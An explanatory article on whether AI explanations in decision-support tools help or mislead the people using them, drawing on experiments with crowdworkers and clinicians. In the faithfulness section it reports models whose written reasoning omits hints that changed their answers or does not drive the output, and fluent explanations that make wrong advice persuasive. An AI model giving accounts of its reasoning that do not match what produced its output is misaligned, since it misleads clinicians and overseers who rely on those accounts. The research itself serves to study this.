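# AI explanations as ready-made justifications: do professionals adopt the machine's reasons as their own?

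## Kinds of AI explanation and three senses of owning a decision

A decision-support system is a computer program that advises a person who has to decide something, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, whether to grant a loan, or whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Many of these systems now also show the person an *AI explanation*, which is any account of why the system gave a particular piece of advice. Designers hope explanations will help people understand the advice better and catch its errors. But people usually also have to justify their decisions to a patient, a court or a manager, and an explanation gives them a ready-made justification.

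One question is whether explanations make people accept advice, right or wrong. Another is whether professionals then treat the machine's reason as their own thinking. The second is harder to study, and answering the first does not settle it.

### One X-ray explained three ways

In an invented case, a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with a cough and a fever. The doctor on duty is not a radiologist. The hospital's system processes the man's chest X-ray and temperature and outputs "pneumonia, probability 0.70".

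A *feature attribution* scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several popular methods share one additive form:

output = baseline + sum of contributions

The baseline is the model's expected output without any information about this patient, say 0.15. If the shadow in the lower right lung adds 0.40 and the fever adds 0.15, the system's output is 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.70.

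Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, calculates the contributions by applying the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, to a model's inputs. Suppose the expected output is 0.45 when only the shadow is known and 0.20 when only the fever is. If the shadow is considered first, it adds 0.30 and the fever then adds 0.25. If the fever is considered first, it adds 0.05 and the shadow then adds 0.50. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving 0.40 for the shadow and 0.15 for the fever. A doctor who reads "+0.15" can't tell from it that the fever matters little on its own but a good deal once there is a shadow.

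For images, the usual feature attribution is a *saliency map*, or *heatmap*, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. Here the doctor sees a red patch over the lower right lung. Most heatmaps show only the relative weight of each region, so the doctor can't add up the regions' contributions. The colour also doesn't show what about the highlighted region mattered.

An *example-based explanation* shows similar past cases and their outcomes. The doctor sees five earlier X-rays from the hospital's archive, four from patients who had pneumonia and one from a patient who had a partly collapsed lung. According to *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), such displays can help clinicians who want real cases as evidence for their decision. The doctor still has to work out how the five X-rays resemble the current one.

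A *natural-language explanation* is a reason written in sentences, today usually by a large language model. An example is "Patchy opacity in the right lower zone with visible air-filled bronchi, consistent with pneumonia." A *chain-of-thought explanation* is a natural-language explanation that sets out the steps leading to the conclusion. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such steps for chest X-rays, based on how radiologists read them. Other systems start with the conclusion. The one that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built for *Fool Me Once?*, a study with clinicians, picks a finding and then generates a sentence to go with it.

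The sentence is the only one of the three displays that a doctor can copy unchanged into the patient's notes. A doctor who wants to use a heatmap to justify the diagnosis has to look at the film to put the red patch into words.

### Whether the explanation matches the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. They argued that nobody can judge faithfulness by inspection, because a person who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

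Doubts about faithfulness apply most strongly to *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the output, by approximating the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that some loss is unavoidable and propose judging faithfulness by degree, according to whether it is sufficient for a given model, task or kind of input.

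Researchers can test how large the loss is by intervening. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around a finding. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor altered everything else. They therefore knew where the decisive evidence lay, and they tested whether 11 attribution methods could find it in six open models. None did so reliably. The best existing method on one dataset reached a 39% overlap with the true region by marking an area so large that it covered virtually all of the expert's box. On another dataset, less than 8% of the area this method marked lay inside the box. The paper promotes its own method,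 which did better on both datasets but still reached only 15% overlap on the second.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid small patches of each X-ray one at a time, recorded which ones changed the model's answer, and compared those patches with the heatmap. For the two families of vision-language model that used the image, the correlation was slightly negative, between -0.05 and -0.17, and on a further dataset it was near zero. Two older-style image classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays did beat the random controls, so heatmaps can carry information about some models. But one of those classifiers still placed only about a fifth of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines.

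Written reasons do somewhat better, though results vary widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 40% of cases for the lowest of 12 models and 90% for the highest. These figures are uncertain. Young had earlier found that using different methods to classify the same answers could change the overall rate by nearly 13 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also disputes the measure itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint.

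Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, avoided that dispute with a more direct test on medical images. They had two models write out their reasoning, changed a single clinical detail in it (such as left to right, or present to absent), put the altered text back as though the model had written it, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 73.5% of eligible cases for one model and 61.6% for the other. The written reasoning therefore contributed to the answer in most cases but had little effect in the rest, and a doctor reading it cannot tell which case applies. Swapping left and right had the least effect of all the changes, which is a concern for surgeons, who must operate on the correct side.

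A written explanation can also read just as well, and persuade clinicians just as much, when the advice is wrong. The model in Kayser and colleagues' study learned to write explanations from real radiology reports, and it generates each one from both the image and the label it has already picked. Suppose the shadow on the man's X-ray is really fluid from a failing heart. The label "pneumonia" is then wrong, but the explanation still sounds like a competent radiologist, and part of it is true, because there is a shadow in the lower right lung. The heatmap has the same problem, since its red patch could be in the same place whether the advice was pneumonia, fluid or collapse. In one of the study's examples, the system wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs and supported this with an explanation that expert radiologists had rated highly for factual correctness.

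Hatherley and colleagues object that critics put too much weight on faithfulness. Human experts' explanations often fail to match the process by which they reached a judgement, and people rely on them all the same. The objection has some merit. The doctor needs a reason for the notes that is true of this patient and supports antibiotics, and an unfaithful explanation can supply one. But it cannot show that the system reached its answer in a bad way. If the system had relied on a mark that portable X-ray machines leave on the film, because hospitals use those machines for sicker patients, a fluent sentence about bronchi would hide that. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who mistakes it for the actual reasoning behind a risk score.

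### Counting reliance

*Acceptance* is the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's advice. *Overreliance* is acceptance of advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejection of advice that is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use *appropriate reliance* to mean accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

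The numbers below are invented. Doctors decide 100 yes/no cases twice, once without explanations and once with them, using a system whose advice is right in 75 of the cases.

| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 10 | 15 |
| Acceptance, all cases | 70% | 83% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 78 |
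| Overreliance | 40% | 60% |

The number of correct decisions is the right advice accepted plus the wrong advice rejected, which is 60 + 15 = 75 without explanations and 68 + 10 = 78 with them. Accuracy rises by three points and overreliance by twenty, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would consider the explanations a success.

Yet the doctors have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations they accepted 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong, a gap of 40 points. With explanations they accepted about 91% and 60%, a gap of 31 points. Their overall accuracy rises only because the system is right three times as often as it is wrong. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the system were right only 50% of the time, the doctors would get 70% of cases right without explanations and about 65% with them. Explanations improve accuracy only when the system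 is right more than about 65% of the time. Any gain in accuracy that an experiment attributes to explanations should therefore be read alongside the system's error rate in that experiment.

Even the overreliance figure mixes cases in which the system misled the doctors with cases in which they would have been wrong anyway. Of the ten pieces of wrong advice that they accepted when no explanations were given, they might have reached the same wrong answer unaided in six, so the system would have misled them in only four. To separate the two, experimenters record a decision before showing the advice and another afterwards. They then count how often people who started out wrong switch to right advice (*relative AI reliance*), and how often people who started out right reject wrong advice (*relative self-reliance*). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22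 experiments and found such multi-step designs in 20. However, a doctor who must commit to an answer first may think harder than one who sees the film and the advice together. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so most of what these measures have shown concerns people without professional training in the task.

### Three ways to own a decision

None of these counts measures what the doctor thinks the decision is based on, or whose decision it is. *Decision ownership*, treating a decision as one's own, has three senses. The first is holding the reasons for the decision, which means the person can give them, believes them, and would reconsider if they turned out false. The second is feeling responsible for the decision, an attitude that researchers mostly measure by asking people. The third is answering for the decision to others, which depends on signatures,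 employers and courts, and hardly at all on anyone's thoughts or feelings.

The junior doctor treating the man with the cough accepts the system's diagnosis of pneumonia, pastes its sentence into the notes and starts antibiotics. In the morning a consultant countersigns the report along with thirty others, without opening the images. A medical student on the ward has studied the film and could argue for pneumonia point by point, but nobody asks her. Two days later the man is worse, and the cause turns out to be his heart. The consultant answers for the decision because her name is on it, but she never met the patient and feels little. The junior doctor lies awake over it but cannot explain why the shadow should have been read as infection rather than fluid. The student had her own reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, though they were mistaken, and she had no part in the decision.

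When a consultant relies too much on an AI, the hospital will still call the consultant to answer for the decision, but no one in the chain of command could explain it from the film. Vasconcelos and colleagues remark that overreliance can amount to handing agency and accountability to the machine. That is not quite right for accountability in the formal sense of answering to others.

Some people who have to answer to others avoid seeing an AI's reasons. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* summarises an experiment in which online participants acted as loan officers and chose whether to see an AI's prediction and, separately, its explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment sought the prediction more often than those on a fixed bonus, but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, particularly when the experimenters framed it as an audit of sensitive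 features such as race and gender. Other participants, who could cut the loan officers' pay, imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender influenced the risk assessment. The participants were not professional lenders, but the result suggests that people may sometimes prefer not to see the machine's reasons, even when those reasons could serve as a ready-made justification.

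### What evidence would answer the two questions

The question about acceptance can be tested fairly cleanly. Experimenters randomly assign people to see the same cases and advice with or without an explanation, include enough wrong advice to measure how often people accept it, and report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. If explanations raise both by similar amounts, people are responding more to the presence of a reason than to its quality. If they raise acceptance of right advice and lower acceptance of wrong advice, they are supporting *scrutiny*, which means checking the advice or its reason against the case.

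Acceptance rates cannot show whether professionals adopt the machine's reasons, because a doctor may follow the advice for reasons she already had, or reject it and still come to believe something she read in the explanation. To test for adoption, researchers would need to give two groups of doctors the same correct diagnosis of pneumonia with different rationales, one citing air-filled bronchi and the other a blurred heart border. Later, with the system switched off, they would ask each doctor why it was pneumonia. If the doctors gave the rationale they had been shown and described it as something they had noticed themselves, that would be strong evidence of adoption. It would not be conclusive, because both signs might be on the film and the explanation might only have drawn attention to them, so at least one rationale should cite a sign that is absent from the film. Philosophers dispute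 whether a reason that a doctor has checked and found true still counts as borrowed, and no experiment of this kind would settle that.

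## Experiments with lay participants: do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Most experiments on whether people accept AI advice use participants with no training in the task. Researchers recruit them through crowdworking websites, where people do short jobs for small payments, and give them decisions that anyone can attempt, such as whether a book review is positive or whether a used car costs too much. Researchers can then collect thousands of decisions on the same cases and control when the advice is wrong.

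A bad explanation ought to give wrong advice away. In most of these experiments it did not, and researchers disagree about why.

### A sign of competence or a cheaper way to check

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) think people rarely read every explanation critically, because doing so is tiring, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. An AI that gives reasons seems more competent than one that gives none, so people accept more of its advice, right or wrong. On this *competence-signal* account, people accept the advice because it comes with a reason, and the content of the reason hardly matters.

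Vasconcelos and colleagues think people are more calculating than that, and weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer pays someone 50 cents and she expects the AI to be wrong one time in five. Checking every answer and correcting the wrong ones then earns her an extra 10 cents per case on average. If checking feels like 30 cents' worth of effort, she will accept the advice unchecked. If an explanation cuts the effort to 5 cents' worth, she will check. If a right answer pays only one cent, checking earns her a fifth of a cent and she probably won't check even with the explanation.

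The accounts differ most clearly over explanations that contain a visible mistake. Under the competence-signal account, such an explanation should still make people accept the wrong advice more often, whereas under the cost-of-checking account it should make them accept it less often, provided the mistake is easier to see in the explanation than in the case itself.

### Reasons that raised acceptance across the board

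Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies crediting explanations with raising accuracy, the AI alone did better than both people alone and people working with the AI. Anything that made participants follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. It was right on 84% of 50 beer reviews and 84% of 50 book reviews, which participants labelled as positive or negative, and on 65% of 20 reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. On the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

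Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a feature attribution that highlighted the most influential words. For the law questions, it was a short written argument, which one of the researchers prepared because they found no automated method that could produce reasonable ones. With about 100 people in each condition, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, participants got 89% right when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words.

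That near-tie hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the beer reviews, better explanations, with highlights picked by hand by a researcher, led more participants to find the AI useful (70%, against 57% of those shown only its confidence) but did not make them more accurate.

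The book reviews were an exception. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, and since participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, they may have come to rely on the AI less. Thirty per cent of the book-review participants reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions. So the people who caught these errors may have done so despite the explanations. Across all tasks, among participants who had explanations and described how they used the AI, only about 5% mentioned using the explanations to check its reasoning.

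Research suggests that explanations can influence people even when their content is meaningless. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which participants followed AI recommendations significantly more often when they saw similar examples or highlighted features, even when these contained random content. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Eiband and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no useful content and can still increase trust. The random-content result is more telling because it concerns behavior, and people don't always act on the trust they report.

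In a pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 lay people decided on 12 loan applications with help from an AI whose recommendation was wrong on four. One group saw which features of an application mattered most to the model, another saw how much money the AI expected the lender to make or lose under each option, and a third saw no explanation. The group with the money forecasts followed the AI more often than those with feature scores or no explanation, especially when the AI was wrong. If explanations worked purely as a sign of the AI's competence, the feature scores should have had much the same effect. The findings, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that some reasons persuade people more than others.

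### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the earlier null results also fit their account. Labelling a review is so easy that highlighted words save no effort, and checking a written argument about a law question takes about as much work as answering the question. This interpretation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and could explain almost any null result unless someone deliberately varies the effort of checking. Their own experiments varied that effort, with 731 crowdworkers solving mazes.

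Each maze had four exits, but participants could reach only one from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In most conditions, the explanation was a line on the maze showing the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the error.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, overreliance was higher on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). Drawing the route made no difference on the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because those were easy to solve anyway. It also didn't reduce overreliance on the medium mazes, although they had predicted it would. On the large mazes (50 by 50), which were the hardest to solve alone, the drawn route reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose.

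In the second experiment, participants read the same kind of route in words ("left, up, right, up") instead of seeing it drawn. They overrelied more than people who saw the drawn route, on both medium and large mazes. An unplanned analysis found no difference in overreliance between people given a route in words and people given no explanation.

The third experiment tried to make mistakes impossible to miss. In one version, the line showing the suggested route stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. Overreliance fell to 0% with the blue line, but only 15 people saw that version, each with about three wrong suggestions. A system that could detect the illegal step and colour it could also have rejected the route, so the result mainly confirms that people don't accept advice they know is wrong.

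In the fourth experiment, participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was 50 cents, and the drawn route again reduced overreliance.

The last experiment measured how much participants valued explanations. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers raised or lowered the smaller payment after each choice to find the point at which the participant had no preference. The difference between the two payments at that point was the explanation's value to the participant. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for one in words. A hundred credits were worth at most ten cents.

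These experiments show that explanations do not always raise overreliance. The results for routes described in words also fit poorly with the competence-signal account, because people were given a reason and did not accept wrong advice more often. But the researchers had deliberately removed anything that might affect trust. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", withheld its accuracy, and gave no feedback during the main task, so a competence signal had little chance to influence people.

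A maze route is also an unusually good explanation. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is correct, and if it crosses one, the explanation is visibly wrong. A heatmap on a chest X-ray offers no similar check. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that feature scores such as SHAP's give only a rough idea of how a model reached its output and may not show whether the output is true. Mishra and colleagues cite a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. On this view, the account based on the effort of checking is sound, but most AI explanations do not make checking easier.

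### More right advice accepted, no more errors caught

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared different kinds of explanation on the same task. Their 274 participants named the species of the bird in each of 12 photographs, with a reference picture of every species available. They answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the photograph with highlights on the regions that influenced the AI, the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, or those two photographs with highlights.

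| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted regions | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

No kind of explanation did significantly better than the AI's suggestion alone. The groups who saw similar photographs gave up correct answers more often than the group without explanations, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. The likely reason is that the system chose photographs that the model processed in much the same way as the one in question, so when the AI mistook one species for another, participants usually saw two real photographs of the wrong species.

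In a separate task, participants guessed what the AI had suggested from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and the explanations were good, people shown similar photographs guessed about 34 points better than people shown highlights. They could tell more easily what the AI had suggested but still abandoned correct answers, which is a problem for both accounts. If explanations worked only as a sign of competence, highlights should have swayed people as much as photographs did. If easily understood explanations were enough to make people check the advice, photographs should have helped them reject errors. However, Casolin and colleagues cite an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples did help people identify wrong advice.

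By 2026 researchers could have a large language model write the explanations for them. Mishra and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and to write a short reason for each verdict. Their 240 participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. Each participant judged 16 listings while seeing the AI's verdicts, and half of the participants also saw its reasons. The verdicts were right 75% of the time.

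Participants accepted 69.9% of the right advice when it came without reasons and 74.6% when it came with them. They rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The experiment detected no change in how people responded to wrong advice, but that doesn't show there was none. Only a quarter of the cases contained wrong advice, so the estimate for wrong advice rests on 960 decisions, against 2,880 for right advice, and is much less precise. We therefore can't conclude that the reasons helped people accept good advice without doing harm when the advice was bad, which would mean people had become better at telling the two apart.

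The reasons multiplied the odds of accepting right advice (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) by 1.26. For wrong advice, the best estimate of this multiplier is about 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.83 to 1.45. That interval includes 1.26, so the reasons may have affected right and wrong advice equally. Evidence of better discernment would be a difference between the two effects. Mishra and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference (p was about 0.4). They warn against reading their result as improved discernment, even though accuracy rose.

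Some participants also saw the verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. People who saw these as well as the written reasons accepted 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict. But they rejected less of the wrong advice, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. Their accuracy was still higher, 66.9% against 61.8%, mainly because the advice was right three times out of four, so accepting more of it helped. Participants could have scored 75% by accepting every verdict.

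Seeing the separate verdicts changed participants' behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. Participants then rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. They treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

### Making people decide or wait before they see the advice

If people skip checking because it takes effort, designers can reorder the task to make skipping harder. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt people as they make a decision so that they think about it. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs already do this in medicine. In the experiment, 199 crowdworkers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the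 meals and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each replacement it suggested.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had a forcing function, meaning they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing function, people followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing functions reversed a little under half of the drop in correct answers caused by the wrong advice. The researchers found no significant differences between the three forcing functions.

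Across all the meals, accuracy on the ingredient was almost the same with forcing functions (57%) as without (56%), which implies that people with forcing functions did slightly worse when the AI was right. Everyone who had the AI's advice could see its explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations caused any of the overreliance.

However, participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex, 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also reported slightly less trust in these systems and less wish to use them, but those differences were not significant. Participants' ratings of trust and preference were negatively correlated with how well they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between interfaces by asking users which they liked would therefore tend to pick one that left them more exposed to errors.

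Forcing functions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking do better on the whole task, including the choice of replacement, when the advice was wrong. People who enjoy it less got better at spotting the ingredient but did not improve significantly on the whole task.

The result doesn't settle the disagreement between the two accounts. Buçinca and colleagues see forcing functions as a way to break the habit of deferring to a system that looks competent, while Vasconcelos and colleagues see them as a way to make accepting advice take more effort.

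### From crowdworkers to professionals

Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to expert users in fields such as medical diagnosis. A radiologist can often see that a reason is wrong where a crowdworker can't, so explanations might help her reject bad advice even if they rarely help lay people. But skill can also make people more susceptible to explanations. In the bird experiment, the kind of explanation made a difference only among participants who were already good at the task. Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Morrison and colleagues in which people with expertise in birds were more easily misled when the AI backed wrong advice with fitting examples.

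The stakes were also tiny. A 50-cent bonus was enough to reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, and far more than that depends on a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor also has other patients waiting, which makes it harder to spend time checking. Without measurements from real work, the cost-of-checking account can't predict whether the higher stakes or the time pressure has the larger effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues say their findings may not generalise to high-stakes decisions.

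Experiments with lay participants involve almost no accountability. A crowdworker who misidentifies a bird loses five cents and never has to defend the answer. Having to justify decisions in writing might itself change how people use the advice. Professionals can also use an explanation as a ready-made justification, which may give them a reason to accept it that crowdworkers didn't have.

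## Experiments with clinicians: heatmaps, feature scores and similar cases

Clinicians often follow wrong advice that comes with no explanation, so experiments on explanations have to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of advice alone. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

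Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed an AI had produced it, but they still followed it in their diagnoses.

About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got the diagnosis wrong both times they received wrong advice. The researchers call these physicians "susceptible". But nobody in the experiment read an X-ray without advice, and some of the X-rays showed disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook it. Some of the susceptible physicians would probably have missed it even without the wrong advice.

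Gaube and colleagues suspect that a doctor who sees a diagnosis first goes looking for signs that fit it. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, but a system that shows its advice next to the X-ray reverses that order. If Gaube and colleagues are right, a heatmap could make things worse by showing the doctor where to find a confirming sign, or better by directing her to a place where there is nothing to see.

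### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. It was a *vignette experiment*, in which participants judge described or recorded cases and their decisions affect no real person. The clinicians saw the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray of patients with acute (sudden) respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

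Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with an AI's ratings of the three diseases. The ratings for three of the six came from a standard model trained to be reasonably accurate, and the rest came from a model that the researchers had biased on purpose. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each rating and 231 to see the ratings alone.

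Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, the gain was 1.5 points larger with heatmaps, but the two intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues put the difference at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, and conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The data are slightly more favorable to heatmaps than that, since they are compatible with heatmaps having removed more than half of the harm, though also with heatmaps having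 added to it. The interval excludes a full recovery, because its upper end is well below the 11.3 points lost.

The study gave heatmaps a fair chance to work, because they made the model's mistake visible. For patients over 80, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which has no bearing on pneumonia. But this mistake was much harder to spot than a route through a wall in the maze experiments. A clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, guess that the model is using it to estimate age, and conclude that the rating gives little information about the lungs. Jabbour, the study's first author, told the university that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

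The results also don't fit the competence-signal account particularly well. If heatmaps had simply made the AI look more capable, they should have worsened clinicians' performance with the biased model. Clinicians did slightly better with them, if anything. Most of the harm came from the biased ratings, which clinicians followed with or without a heatmap.

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of such software transparent enough for clinicians to review. The heatmaps in this experiment did display the faulty logic, but clinicians' accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points.

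### Marks in the right place

Annotations on an X-ray help more when they always point to the disease. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. They varied whether an annotation showed where the suggested condition could be seen, and whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a radiologist. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine performed 5.66% better with annotations. Radiologists performed 3.41% better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

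The gains for radiologists and non-radiologists were similar, and the statistical model did not test whether annotations helped one group more than the other, although the paper's title attributes the benefit to non-radiologists. On the hardest film, annotations seemed to help radiologists considerably as well. The safer reading is that a correct annotation helps people who might otherwise miss something, and that radiologists miss less.

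All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the films would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show overreliance. The non-radiologists rated the quality of annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the experiment didn't test whether annotations would raise ratings of wrong advice as much. The annotations also marked the condition itself, which heatmaps often miss, as the tests on vision-language models showed.

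*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, includes two further experiments on heatmaps. In the first, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap added.

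The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. If every surgeon graded every scan, it amounts to about seven more correct answers in 875, and some of those may have come from looking at the scans again, since the heatmap was shown last. The heatmaps changed some minds, but 31% of the changes they prompted were wrong. A surgeon who revises an answer because of a heatmap therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of improving it, which is much less impressive than the 88.5% suggests.

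In the second experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their overreliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor attribution algorithm can't explain this result.

Outside the laboratory, AI predictions have sometimes had no effect on clinicians' diagnoses, even when shown with heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received an AI's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

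### Feature scores at the bedside

Feature scores seem easier to interpret than heatmaps because their inputs already have names. A clinician who reads "low blood pressure" doesn't have to work out what a patch of colour refers to.

In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues asked health workers to estimate the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack. Participants read the patient's history, gave an estimate, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a second estimate. Each participant did this for one patient with an explanation and for a similar patient without one. The explanation coloured the past conditions that had most influenced the AI's prediction and showed conditions missing from the patient's record that would have changed the prediction. It came with a short written summary.

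The researchers measured how far participants moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The AI always predicted a heart attack, which counted as an estimate of 100%. A nurse who moves from 50% to 65% has covered 15 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the advice, a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.31 with explanations and lower without them.

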